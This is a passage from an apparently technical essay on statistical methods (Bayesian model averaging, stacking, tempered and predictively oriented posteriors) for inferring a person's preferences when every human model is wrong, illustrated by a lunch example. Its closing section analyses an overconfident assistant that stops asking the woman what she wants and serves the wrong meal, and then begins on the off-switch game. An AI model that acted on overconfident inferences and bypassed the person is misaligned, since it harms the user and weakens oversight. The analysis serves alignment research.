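The analyst first fits each model separately. Then, for each observation in turn, the analyst removes it, refits the model to the rest of the data, and records the probability that the refitted model gives to the missing observation. This is called leave-one-out cross-validation. It stops a flexible model from gaining credit for fitting random quirks in data it has already seen. The weights solve

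$$\max_{w}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k=1$$

where $y_i$ is the missing observation and $y_{-i}$ is all the others. The inner sum is the mixture's probability for that observation. Its logarithm is the mixture's log score, so stacking maximises the average log score. With enough data, this amounts to finding the mixture with the smallest KL divergence from the real behaviour.

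Refitting every model once per observation would be slow, so Yao and colleagues fit each model once and draw samples from its posterior. To approximate a fit without a given observation, they give less weight to samples that make that observation likely. They found that the resulting estimates were poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter, so stacking can be unstable on short records.

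In one simulation, Yao and colleagues compared stacking with BMA on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates were normal distributions with the same variance and integer means from 1 to 8, so none was true. They repeated the simulation 500 times at each sample size and scored the predictions on 200 new observations. As the samples grew, BMA settled on the candidate with mean 3, while stacking combined several candidates. Stacking had the better log score in all but the smallest samples.

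No mixture of these candidates is exactly right either. A mixture with 60 percent weight on the candidate with mean 3 and 40 percent on the one with mean 4 has the correct mean of 3.4, but its variance is 1.24 instead of 1. Its KL divergence from the truth is still only about 0.01 nats, compared with 0.08 for the candidate with mean 3 alone.

Yao and colleagues also added extra copies of the candidate with mean 4 to the list. Each copy had its own share of prior probability, so BMA's predictions shifted towards a mean of 4 and got worse. The copies made no new mixtures possible, so they did not affect stacking's predictions. A bias library could therefore include five near-identical temptation models without changing the stacked prediction much.

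### Scoring models alone or together

BMA collapses because it assumes that a single model generated the whole record. For models with no unknown parameters, the difference from stacking comes down to the order of a sum and a product:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k}w_k\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid M_k)}_{\text{one model for the whole record}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}w_k\,p(y_i\mid M_k)}_{\text{a new draw for each observation}}$$

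The left expression is the probability of the data if someone picks one model at random and uses it for every observation. BMA starts from this expression, with the prior probabilities as weights, and updates them. The right expression is the probability if someone picks a new model at random for each observation, and stacking maximises its logarithm. The left expression is linear in the weights, so no mixture can exceed the value for the best single model, whereas in the right expression a mixture can do better than any of its members.

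Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls BMA "soft model selection" and uses three overlapping circles to show how it differs from combining models. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of the circles. Each circle is a candidate rule for membership, and a majority vote is always right. BMA instead shifts its weight to the circle that fits best alone, so its accuracy falls as the training data grow. The shift would happen even if two candidates had error rates of 20 and 19.99 percent. Minka proposes applying Bayes' rule to combinations of the candidates.

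Leave-one-out scores alone do not prevent the collapse. Pseudo-BMA uses them but scores each model separately and multiplies the scores over all the observations. The eight normal distributions have no parameters to fit, so their pseudo-BMA weights are identical to their BMA weights. A variant, pseudo-BMA+, averages the weights over many randomly reweighted versions of the data, much as BayesBag averages over resampled versions. In Yao and colleagues' simulations without a true model, pseudo-BMA+ predicted better than BMA but worse than stacking.

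Stacking can also find a true model if the library contains one. In another simulation, Yao and colleagues compared 15 regressions, each with one more variable than the last, of which only the largest was correct. With large samples, stacking put all its weight on the correct model, but BMA did not, because its weights depended on the priors for the coefficients.

### What kind of thing a stacking weight is

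Stacking has a Bayesian justification that does not require any candidate to be true. In *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, Clyde and Iversen (2013) treat the models as possible actions instead of possible states of the world. An analyst who weights two models 60 to 40 is choosing how to predict, and need not believe that the first has a 60 percent chance of being true. On data from a case-control study, which compares people who have a condition with people who do not, their average predicted more accurately than the proxy models.

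Le and Clarke proved that, for a given set of weights, the average leave-one-out loss approaches the loss that a Bayesian would expect on the next observation as the data grow. Weights that minimise the leave-one-out loss therefore come to minimise the expected loss too. The proof covers squared error, absolute error and the log score, but only in the M-complete situation. Le and Clarke define M-open problems as those where no true model is conceivable, so the convergence is undefined there.

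Zulj and colleagues point out that this proof takes its averages over data as the posterior expects them, and not over data from the real source. For Bayesian linear regression, they proved a result about the real source:

$$\frac{L(\hat w)}{\inf_{w}L(w)}\;\to\;1$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\hat w$ is the weights stacking chooses, and the denominator is the lowest loss any weights could achieve. With enough data, stacking therefore predicts about as well as the best weighting of the same models, and at least as well as the best single model.

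All these guarantees are about predicting outcomes. Le and Clarke write that outside the M-closed situation, the weights "can only be interpreted as an index for a class of actions". When they combine point predictions, they allow weights that are negative or do not add up to one. In their analysis of 517 forest fires, the weights that predicted best added up to 0.91 with one kind of model and 1.28 with another.

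A large weight can also reflect a fault in some other model. In *Model stacking and LOO (brms models)*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, two simple models kept some weight alongside a larger model that contained them both. A respondent suggested that the larger model's prior was too vague and that mixing in the simpler models partly made up for it.

### Programs written by a language model

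Stacking has also been tested on models written by a language model. The Large Language Bayes system starts from a description of a problem in ordinary language. A language model writes many candidate statistical models as short programs, and the system fits each one and averages the results by BMA. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced BMA with a form of stacking.

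They set three tasks, each to predict the expected yearly losses of US counties from one natural hazard. For each task, the language model Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 programs from the description alone. Bhide and colleagues removed duplicates and programs that did not run, fitted the rest to 20 counties, and tested the averages on 10 others. In the table, a higher log score (closer to zero) is better:

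| Hazard | BMA's largest weight | Stacking's largest weights | Log score, BMA | Log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

After only 20 observations, BMA put all its weight on one program each time. Stacking split the weight between two programs, with a very small share on a third for hurricanes. Stacking gave no weight to the program that had all of BMA's weight for hurricanes, yet the two averages predicted almost equally well.

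This was not plain stacking. Exact leave-one-out probabilities were too hard to compute, so Bhide and colleagues used a lower bound on each one. They also added a penalty for moving away from BMA's weights:

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\exp(\mathrm{ELBO}_{i,k})\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(w^{\mathrm{BMA}}\,\|\,w)$$

Here $\mathrm{ELBO}_{i,k}$ is the lower bound on the log probability that program $k$ gives to county $i$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. They chose $\lambda$ by testing a few values on validation data.

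Bhide and colleagues take the near-equal scores as a sign that spreading the weight does not reduce accuracy and better represents the uncertainty about the models. But the test covered only ten counties, and the scores give no reason to prefer either set of weights. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show that the spread-out weights match the true uncertainty, and that the mixture still depends on which programs the language model happened to write.

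### Using the weights for other conclusions

Large Language Bayes uses the weights to combine the programs' posteriors for hidden quantities as well as their predictions of new observations. *A Unified Framework for Multiple Exposure Distributed Lag Non-Linear Models* (2026) does much the same in research on air pollution and health. It weights models by how well they predict, then uses those weights to average their posteriors for the quantity researchers want to estimate. Inferring a reward from stacked human models would work the same way, by averaging the models' posteriors for the reward.

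Yao and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong, using two theories of what voters want. In one, voters prefer the candidate whose position is closest to their own, and in the other, they prefer a candidate who leans strongly to their side of a neutral point. The variables for the two theories were highly correlated in data on US Senate elections. They averaged 48 regressions, none of which included the variables for both theories.

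With one way of measuring the candidates' positions, BMA estimated the effect of closeness as −0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.95. Stacking estimated it as 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00, because regressions with the closeness variable did not improve the mixture's predictions. This can easily happen when another variable carries nearly the same information, so the stacked estimate does not establish that closeness has no effect. Yao and colleagues expect the stacked estimates to be more reliable than BMA's, but their evidence for this comes from tests of prediction.

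### Stacking the human models in the meal example

No published study seems to stack human models to infer a reward, but this is based on a single search of preprints, which could easily have missed one. The search found only work on misspecified human models, such as that of Hong and colleagues. The meal example can at least show what stacking would do.

In the original library, noisy rationality predicts 75 percent healthy picks if the woman prefers healthy food and 25 percent if she prefers tempting food, while mild temptation predicts 55 and 15 percent. These predictions are fixed, so leaving out an observation does not change them, and stacking only has to find the mixture that best predicts her picks. Many mixtures predict exactly 38 percent, her real rate:

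| Mixture | Total weight on the right reward |
|---|---|
| 26% noisy rationality, prefers healthy; 74% noisy rationality, prefers tempting | 26% |
| 38.3% noisy rationality, prefers healthy; 61.7% mild temptation, prefers tempting | 38.3% |
| 43.3% mild temptation, prefers healthy; 56.7% noisy rationality, prefers tempting | 43.3% |
| 57.5% mild temptation, prefers healthy; 42.5% mild temptation, prefers tempting | 57.5% |

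The first and last rows give the extreme weights, and blends of these mixtures give every weight in between. All of them predict her lunches perfectly and identically, with a KL divergence of zero, compared with 0.041 nats per choice for the pair that BMA converges to.

No score based on predicting these lunches can choose between them. At the best weights, the gain from moving a little weight towards pair $k$ depends on the average of $q_k(a)/m(a)$, where $q_k(a)$ is the pair's probability for action $a$ and $m(a)$ is the mixture's. Moving weight helps only if this average is above 1. Once the mixture matches the real frequencies $p(a)$,

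$$\sum_a p(a)\,\frac{q_k(a)}{m(a)}=\sum_a q_k(a)=1$$

for every pair, whether its reward is right or wrong. Extra lunches would estimate the 38 percent more precisely but leave the range from 26 to 57.5 percent as wide as before.

An analyst could get a single answer by adding another rule, but that rule would then determine the inferred reward. Choosing the most even weights would put about 41 percent on the right reward. After 300 lunches, a very light penalty for moving away from BMA's weights, like the one Bhide and colleagues used, would put about 26 percent on it. This is because BMA puts almost all its weight on noisy rationality with the wrong reward.

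Another option is to infer a reward under each human model first and then stack the two models. The inferred reward favors tempting food under noisy rationality and healthy food under mild temptation, so the only mixture that predicts 38 percent puts 43.3 percent of the weight on the right reward. This weight is much steadier than BMA's. The change of eight lunches in 300 that reverses BMA's conclusion raises the stacking weight only from 43 to 52 percent.

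A weight of 43 percent describes a woman whose preference and way of choosing are redrawn at every lunch, not the probability that she prefers healthy food. It also depends on how often she gives in to temptation. If stronger temptation reduced her healthy picks to 20 percent, a mixture that predicted them exactly could put at most 12.5 percent of its weight on the right reward, even though her preference hadn't changed.

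Adding the true model to the candidates let BMA identify the right reward, but it would not do so for stacking. The true model, which combines strong temptation with a preference for healthy food, predicts 38 percent alone, so stacking could give it all the weight. But the old mixtures predict just as well, so the weight on the right reward could now be anything from 26 to 100 percent. BMA can distinguish the true model from these mixtures because it assumes that one pair produced all the lunches, which is true here. In the simulation with 15 regressions, stacking did find the true model, because no mixture of the smaller models could predict as well.

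### When good prediction is enough

Some users of a human model don't need to know the reward. For example, a canteen that serves 100 lunches to people like this woman needs to prepare about 38 healthy meals. Every best-predicting mixture gives that number, so the canteen can ignore the disagreement about what its customers want. BMA, after its collapse, would give 25.

Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, make a broader case for prediction in the social sciences. They consider accurate prediction a fundamental goal of statistics, and argue that conclusions from a model that predicts the observed data badly are hard to trust. They combine stacking with checks of how well data simulated from the models match the real data on the features relevant to the research question, and apply this method to differences in reading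 ability between groups of students.

Their argument gives a good reason to distrust the pair that BMA selects for the woman. But even perfect predictions at the counter may not carry over to other situations. Suppose the canteen starts taking orders a day ahead, when the tempting meal is out of sight. In both human models, people who prefer healthy food would then order the healthy meal 75 percent of the time, and people who prefer tempting food would order it 25 percent of the time. The mixtures that made the same predictions at the counter now predict from 38 to 54 percent healthy orders, while the woman's real rate is 75 percent.

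### Adding situations, and letting the weights vary

Adding the advance orders to the record gives stacking direct evidence about how much weight each reward should have, because in this library advance orders depend only on the reward. With 300 choices at the counter and 300 advance orders, the range shrinks to a single best mixture. This mixture uses only the temptation model, with about 85 percent of the weight on a preference for healthy food and 15 percent on a preference for tempting food.

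This is much closer to what she wants, but 85 percent is not a probability. With only 100 advance orders, it would be 72 percent, because stacking chooses the weights that give the best average score over the mix of situations in the record. The mixture also fits neither situation well. With equal numbers of counter picks and advance orders, it predicts 49 percent healthy picks at the counter and 67 percent in advance, when the real figures are 38 and 75. BMA is better at finding the reward here. With either number of advance orders, it puts nearly all its probability on the right reward, because noisy rationality with a preference for tempting food predicts the advance orders very badly.

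New situations narrow the range only if pairs with different rewards predict different behaviour in them. If the library included both the strong-temptation model and the one in which she prefers tempting food but orders healthy food out of guilt, any split of the weight between them could fit both situations perfectly, so the weight on the right reward could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

Stacking can also let the weights differ between situations. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that does this and pulls the weights for situations with few observations towards the overall average. The paper also proves that when the models' predictions are clearly separated, a model's ordinary stacking weight is close to the share of observations for which it gives the highest probability. This roughly holds even for the two human models in the meal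 example. The mild temptation model gives the higher probability of the two to healthy picks, which make up 38 percent of the record, and its stacking weight is 43 percent.

Yao and colleagues tested hierarchical stacking, which lets the weights vary with the input, on a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh. The survey asked whether people with arsenic in their wells would switch to a neighbour's. One model fitted badly where arsenic levels were high, and it got less weight there. Over 50 random splits of the data, hierarchical stacking predicted better than both ordinary stacking and the best single model. Yao and colleagues also recommend using the method to find where a model fails, which would be useful for a bias library. If a temptation model lost its weight only at the counter, it would probably have the wrong strength of temptation.

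Using separate weights for each situation brings back the original difficulty in inferring the reward. The weight on a preference for healthy food would be 100 percent for the woman's advance orders, but could again be anything from 26 to 57.5 percent for her lunches at the counter. The predictions would be exact in both situations, but the method does not assume that she wants the same thing in both. The analyst has to add that assumption to use her advance orders as evidence about what she wants at lunch.

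## Posteriors that stay wide when every model is wrong

Stacking chooses its weights only by how well they predict, so they are not probabilities that a model or a reward is right. Other methods keep a posterior but change how it is computed, so that more data doesn't necessarily lead to near-certainty. Tempering makes each observation count for less. Predictively oriented posteriors score the models' averaged prediction instead of each model's own. A prior over departures from the models sets aside some probability for behaviour that none of them describes. Each of these methods can keep the posterior wide, but this helps reward inference only if the width reflects uncertainty about what the person wants.

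### Tempering the likelihood

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(r,M_k\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid r,M_k)^{\eta}\,P(r\mid M_k)\,P(M_k)$$

With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the posterior equals the prior. With $\eta=0.1$, ten choices shift the odds as much as one choice normally does. If a human model has further unknowns, such as the strength of a temptation, the power $\eta$ applies to the likelihood at each possible value of those unknowns, before averaging over them. Applying it to the marginal likelihood generally gives a different answer. A learning rate also differs from an inferred noise level, because the noise level changes the behaviour that a human model predicts.

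After 300 of the woman's lunches, 114 of them healthy, ordinary BMA gives the wrong reward a probability of 99.4 percent. With $\eta=0.1$, that probability falls to about 63 percent and depends less on the sample. The eight extra healthy picks that reverse BMA's near-certainty would, with $\eta=0.1$, only raise the probability that she prefers healthy food from 37 to 62 percent.

However, tempering fixed pairs does not change which pair fits best. On average, the log odds between two pairs grow by $\eta n$ times the difference in KL divergence, so any fixed positive rate only delays the collapse. With $\eta=0.1$, 3,000 lunches have the effect that 300 had before, and the wrong reward again has a probability of 99.4 percent. At three choices a day, the system takes about two and a half years to assign it 99 percent probability, instead of three months.

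An analyst could prevent the collapse by lowering the rate as the record grows. If $\eta$ were $30/n$, the record would never count for more than 30 choices, and the probability of the wrong reward would stay at 63 percent as long as she kept picking the healthy meal 38 percent of the time. With a limit of 100 choices, it would stay at 85 percent. The remaining uncertainty about her reward would then depend on a limit that the analyst chose and could not check against her lunches.

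### Matching the width to the real variation

One principled way to set the learning rate starts from a fault in the posterior of a single wrong model. Suppose the model has one unknown number, such as the reward gap between two meals. In large samples, the posterior is approximately a normal distribution around the best estimate. Its variance and the variance of the estimate from one sample to the next are about

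$$\text{posterior: }\frac{1}{nV}\qquad\qquad\text{estimate: }\frac{D}{nV^2}$$

Here $V$ is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the best-fitting value, and $D$ measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood there varies between observations. The two variances agree when the model is right, because $V$ then equals $D$, but they usually differ when it is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved the result for the posterior in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012). A 95 percent posterior interval from a wrong model therefore need not contain even the best-fitting value in 95 percent of samples.

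Suppose the woman chooses a lunch each Monday and eats it for five days, so her 300 lunches contain only 60 decisions. A noisy rationality model with $\beta=1$ and an adjustable reward gap treats the lunches as 300 independent choices. It estimates a gap of −0.49, which favours tempting food, with a standard error of 0.12. But across records like hers, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the model's 95 percent intervals contain the best-fitting value only about 62 percent of the time.

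Setting $\eta$ to $V/D$, which is 0.2 here, makes the posterior exactly wide enough. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that a wrong model's intervals can be too narrow or too wide, depending on what actually generated the data. If the woman tended to follow a burger with a salad, the model's intervals would be too wide and the appropriate $\eta$ would be above 1.

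In practice, nobody knows $V$ and $D$ exactly. Jewson lists several ways to set the rate from data, including matching the posterior's spread to that of estimates from randomly reweighted data, and choosing the rate so that intervals contain the target as often as they should. But one rate generally cannot correct the width for several unknowns. For example, a model might need a rate of 0.2 for the reward gap and 0.6 for the strength of discounting.

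Even with a perfect correction, the posterior estimates the wrong quantity. With $\eta=0.2$, the woman's 95 percent interval runs from about −1.0 to 0.0, but her real reward gap is 1.10. The interval measures uncertainty about the gap that best fits her behaviour under noisy rationality, so with more weeks of lunches it narrows around −0.49. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) proves that tempered posteriors have the same kind of normal limit, assuming they concentrate around the best-fitting value.

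Tempering is more useful when the best-fitting value is also the right one. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) points out that even then, intervals from an untempered posterior can contain that value far more or less often than they should. Suppose a friend who feels no temptation also decides once a week. The noisy-rationality model would infer her reward correctly, and tempering would correct the overconfidence from counting each decision five times.

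### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, choose the learning rate based on predictive performance. Their main experiment averages over 51 regression models with 0 to 50 predictors. In the simulated data, only the first four predictors affect the outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1.

For each observation, they toss a simulated coin. If it lands tails, they draw the predictors at random and add noise to the outcome. If it lands heads, they set the predictors and the outcome to zero, so the point lies exactly on the true line. Every model assumes that the noise level is the same for all observations, so none is correct. But the model with four predictors contains the right coefficients, and it is the simplest of the models that come closest to the truth in KL divergence.

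Ordinary Bayes nevertheless favoured models with many unnecessary predictors. Its predictions had a large squared error, much larger than its posterior implied. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed even more data when the list went up to 100 predictors. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise the same everywhere, ordinary Bayes did very well with either list. Cross-validation also had serious problems with the uneven noise.

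Spreading the posterior over complex models helps because their average can approximate the uneven noise. Where every predictor is zero, the coefficients make no difference, so all the models can make the same precise prediction. Elsewhere, different coefficients give different predictions, and averaging them produces a wide one. The average can therefore have a better log score than any single model, even when its coefficients are far from the right ones.

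SafeBayes corrects this by scoring models drawn from the posterior one at a time. For each candidate learning rate, it goes through the data in order and calculates the tempered posterior from the observations so far. It then records the loss that a single model drawn from this posterior would have on the next observation, averaged over the possible draws. The chosen rate has the lowest total:

$$\hat\eta=\arg\min_\eta\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P_\eta(\cdot\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}\big[-\ln p(y_i\mid\theta)\big]$$

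Here $\theta$ stands for a model together with its coefficients and noise level. Scoring the averaged prediction instead, as ordinary Bayesian methods do, would tend to give a rate close to 1 and no improvement. Grünwald and van Ommen tried 25 rates between 1 and 1/256. In a version with polynomial curves and 100 observations, SafeBayes chose about 0.4.

In the main experiment, SafeBayes soon found the model with four predictors and predicted far better than ordinary Bayes. It needed about twice as many observations as with correct models, as one would expect when half the points contain almost no information. Grünwald and van Ommen chose this kind of data to cause problems, and they say further study is needed to determine whether similar problems occur in real data.

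SafeBayes helps the posterior reach the least-wrong model. In the regression, that model has the right coefficients, but in the meal example the least-wrong pair has the wrong reward, so SafeBayes would not help recover the woman's reward. Between the two leading pairs, the expected total loss falls as $\eta$ rises, because a higher learning rate shifts weight faster to the pair that predicts slightly better. SafeBayes would therefore tend to leave the rate at 1, and the posterior would collapse as before.

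### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, do the opposite of SafeBayes and score the averaged prediction. The ordinary posterior is the solution to an optimisation problem, and their method changes one term in it. For a library in which pair $k$ has weight $Q_k$ and gives action $a$ the probability $q_k(a)$, the two problems are

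$$\text{ordinary:}\quad\min_Q\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k Q_k\ln q_k(a_i)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n}$$

$$\text{predictively oriented:}\quad\min_Q\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_k Q_k\,q_k(a_i)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n}$$

where $\Pi$ is the prior. The last term penalises weights that are far from the prior, and it fades as the record grows.

The ordinary problem averages the pairs' separate losses, so as the penalty for leaving the prior fades, the best solution puts all the weight on one pair. The predictively oriented problem uses the loss of the mixture's prediction instead, so two pairs whose errors go in opposite directions can offset each other and both keep weight, no matter how long the record is. The method resembles stacking with a penalty for leaving the prior, but it also applies to the continuous parameters of a single model.

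McLatchie and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that assumes normally distributed data with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. When the data fitted this description, their posterior behaved much like one that averages separate scores. For three data sources that did not fit, the posterior based on separate scores still concentrated around a single mean. Theirs kept a range of means and predicted the data reasonably well. (For this comparison they used a different score from the logarithm.)

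Suppose the data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. No single mean makes the model wide enough, but averaging over means that have a variance of 3 reproduces their distribution exactly. As the data accumulate, the log-score version of the posterior therefore settles on a standard deviation of about 1.7. It stays this wide because the extra spread improves the model's predictions, even though with 10,000 observations the sample average already locates the true mean to within a few hundredths.

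Sometimes this spread reflects real differences between people. McLatchie and colleagues analysed 5,988 putts by professional golfers, using a model in which distance affects every putt in the same way. Their posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they suggest could reflect two groups of golfers. Applying a bias library to a whole canteen might similarly put weight on both rewards because some customers prefer healthy food and others prefer tempting food, but this explanation doesn't apply to one woman with a stable preference.

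The method's guarantees are about prediction. If some average of the models predicts better than any single model, then under the paper's conditions and with enough independent data, the new posterior has a lower expected loss than one based on separate scores, and its loss approaches that of the best average. If some average matches the real distribution exactly, the predictions converge to that distribution. In a test on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, the method's prediction intervals for redshift (the stretching of light from distant objects) contained the right value at a rate much closer to the stated one than ordinary Bayesian intervals did.

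McLatchie and colleagues also prove that the weights converge to those of the best average, but only if different weightings make different predictions. This condition fails for the woman's lunches because, as stacking showed, many mixtures predict exactly 38 percent healthy picks. The penalty therefore selects the mixture closest to the prior. If all four pairs start equally likely, the right reward gets about 41 percent of the weight. If the right reward starts at 80 percent, divided equally between the two human models, it ends with about 45 percent. These figures stay the same however many lunches the system goes on to observe, so they don't measure the evidence the lunches provide about her reward.

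### A prior that allows for departures

Another way to keep a posterior wide is to give some prior probability to the possibility that every listed model is wrong. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, studied when this works. They consider linear problems in which the researcher has unlimited data, so the only uncertainty left comes from misspecification. The model implies that some measured quantities $Y$ equal $X\theta$, where $X$ is known and $\theta$ is the number of interest. The truth may differ from this by a departure $\delta$:

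$$Y-X\theta=\delta,\qquad P(\theta\mid Y)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,\pi(Y-X\theta)$$

The function $\pi$ is the prior density of the departure. Because $Y$ is known, each value of $\theta$ requires one particular departure, and $\theta$ is plausible only if that departure is plausible. The pseudo-true value is the $\theta$ that requires the smallest departure. It corresponds to the least-wrong model, though here the researcher chooses how to measure a departure's size.

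Suppose the woman picks the healthy meal 38 percent of the time at the counter and 75 percent of the time when she orders a day ahead. Under noisy rationality with $\beta=1$, the first rate implies a reward gap of −0.49 and the second a gap of 1.10. No single $\theta$ fits both rates. If both situations count equally, the pseudo-true value is the average of the two gaps, about 0.30.

A researcher who assumes that departures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a posterior centered on 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.07. This all but rules out the real gap of 1.10. As the assumed departures get smaller, the posterior concentrates on 0.30, even though each of the two records misses that value by about 0.8. Andrews and colleagues prove that this happens for a wide class of priors whose density falls quickly for large departures. Under such priors, the inferred departure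 is no larger than it has to be, even when the data show that the model is badly wrong.

Now suppose the researcher gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a broader prior, in which departures have a standard deviation of 1. The conflict between the records is about $10^{26}$ times more probable under the broader prior, so that prior gets almost all the posterior weight. With a flat prior on $\theta$, the posterior is still centred on 0.30, but its standard deviation is now 0.71. It gives a probability of about 67 percent that she prefers healthy food and no longer excludes 1.10.

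Andrews and colleagues prove in general that if the data show any misfit, mixing in even a tiny share of a fixed prior that allows every departure from the model stops the posterior from concentrating. In the limit, the posterior is the one that the broader prior alone would give. If the model fits the data perfectly and there are more measurements than unknowns, the posterior still concentrates on the pseudo-true value.

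The second half of the result matters most for the woman's reward. Suppose both records came from tempting counters, with 38 percent healthy picks at each. A reward gap of −0.49 would fit both records perfectly, and the posterior would concentrate on it despite the broader prior. Andrews and colleagues divide a departure from the model into a detectable part, which makes the model fit badly, and an undetectable part, which only shifts the estimate of $\theta$. When temptation is equally strong at both counters, its whole effect is undetectable.

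They also construct intervals whose width grows with the misfit, with no limit on how wrong the model can be. For every prior in the class they study, these intervals contain the true value at the stated rate, averaged over that prior. But with only the woman's counter picks and advance orders, the 95 percent interval for her reward gap runs from about −9.8 to 10.4. Evidence from more situations would help narrow the interval, since the multiplier in the formula falls from 12.7 with two situations to 2.3 with ten.

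The guarantee assumes a prior in which departures average zero, which is a poor fit for biases. Temptation, for example, pushes people towards the tempting meal whenever it acts. If nine of the ten situations involved a tempting counter and one was an advance order, the estimate would be about −0.33, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.69 to 0.03. That interval excludes her real gap of 1.10.

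### An entry for unlisted behaviour

A bias library could apply the same idea by adding an entry for behaviour that its listed models don't describe. Suppose the meal library gives 1 percent of its prior probability to an "unlisted" human model and divides the rest equally among the four original pairs. In the unlisted model, every rate of healthy picks from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, whichever food the woman prefers.

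After 300 lunches, 114 of them healthy, this model fits about 16,000 times better than noisy rationality with the wrong reward. It gets 99.8 percent of the posterior probability, and the probability that she prefers healthy food returns to 50 percent. This is better than near-certainty about the wrong reward, and the uncertainty here is about the reward, but it comes from the prior. An analyst who assumed that even people with unlisted biases usually pick what they prefer would conclude that she probably prefers tempting food. Andrews and colleagues likewise note that when the posterior fails to concentrate, researchers with different priors reach different conclusions.

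The unlisted model also does not protect against a wrong reward that fits well. Suppose the only listed human model is noisy rationality with an adjustable reward gap, so that a preference for tempting food allows any rate of healthy picks from 0 to 50 percent. After the same 300 lunches, the unlisted model has only about 1 percent of the probability, and the wrong reward has about 99.5 percent.

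### The cost when the library is right

Methods that guard against a wrong library can also slow down learning from a right one. The table gives the probability or weight of the right reward in the meal example, with 38 percent healthy picks throughout. The last column adds the true strong-temptation model to the library:

| Method | 100 choices | 300 choices | 3,000 choices | 100 choices, true model added |
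|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BMA | 15% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 98% |
| Learning rate of 0.1 | 41% | 37% | 0.6% | 63% |
| Predictively oriented posterior | 41% | 41% | 41% | 53% |
| 1% prior on unlisted behaviour | 22% | 50% | 50% | 98% |

With the true model in the library, BMA with a learning rate of 0.1 needs 1,000 choices to reach the 98 percent that ordinary BMA reaches after 100. Choosing the rate from the data, as SafeBayes does, can reduce this slowdown. When the regression models were correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in the main experiment. In a related experiment with a single 50-predictor model, it predicted better than ordinary Bayes because the prior favored coefficients much larger than the true ones.

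For predictively oriented posteriors, McLatchie and colleagues prove that the loss in predictive accuracy shrinks towards zero when the model is right. Their guarantee for the parameters is weaker, with the error shrinking at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ compared with the usual $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four. They attribute the slower rate to the learning rate used in their proof, which grows only with the square root of $n$, and not to scoring the averaged prediction.

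In the meal example, more data do not help the predictively oriented posterior, because mixtures of the other pairs predict as well as the true pair. The true pair gets only about 17 percent of the weight, and the right reward stays at about 53 percent.

Including the unlisted model barely lowers the probability of the right reward here. That model spreads its probability over every possible rate of healthy picks, so after 100 choices the true pair fits about eight times better. The true pair also starts with far more prior probability. If the prior on unlisted behaviour were 50 percent instead of 1 percent, the probability of the right reward after 100 choices would drop to about 78 percent.

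## What an overconfident assistant does: asking and deferring

Suppose an assistant serves the woman's lunch and can first ask which food she really wants. It gains 1 for serving the right meal and loses 1 for serving the wrong one. Asking costs 0.05 and brings a reliable answer. If the assistant gives its favoured reward a probability of $p$, serving without asking is worth $2p-1$ on average, whereas knowing the answer would guarantee a gain of 1. To the assistant, an answer therefore seems worth

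$$1-(2p-1)=2(1-p)$$

After 300 lunches, ordinary BMA gives the wrong reward a probability of 99.4 percent. An answer seems worth only 0.012 to the assistant, so it does not ask. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability is 63 percent and an answer seems worth 0.74, so the assistant asks and finds out that she prefers healthy food. The answer is actually worth 2 in both cases, because it turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1.

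The assistant stops asking when its confidence passes 97.5 percent. If she keeps picking the healthy meal 38 percent of the time, it reaches that level after about 214 choices, or ten weeks at three a day. An answer that settled the next 1,000 meals would be worth more, and at 99.4 percent confidence the assistant would still value it at about 12. But after about 620 choices, the assistant would no longer consider even this question worthwhile.

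### The off-switch game

Some researchers have proposed that doubt about the reward could also give a machine a reason to accept correction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward. To do well, the robot has to learn from what the person does.

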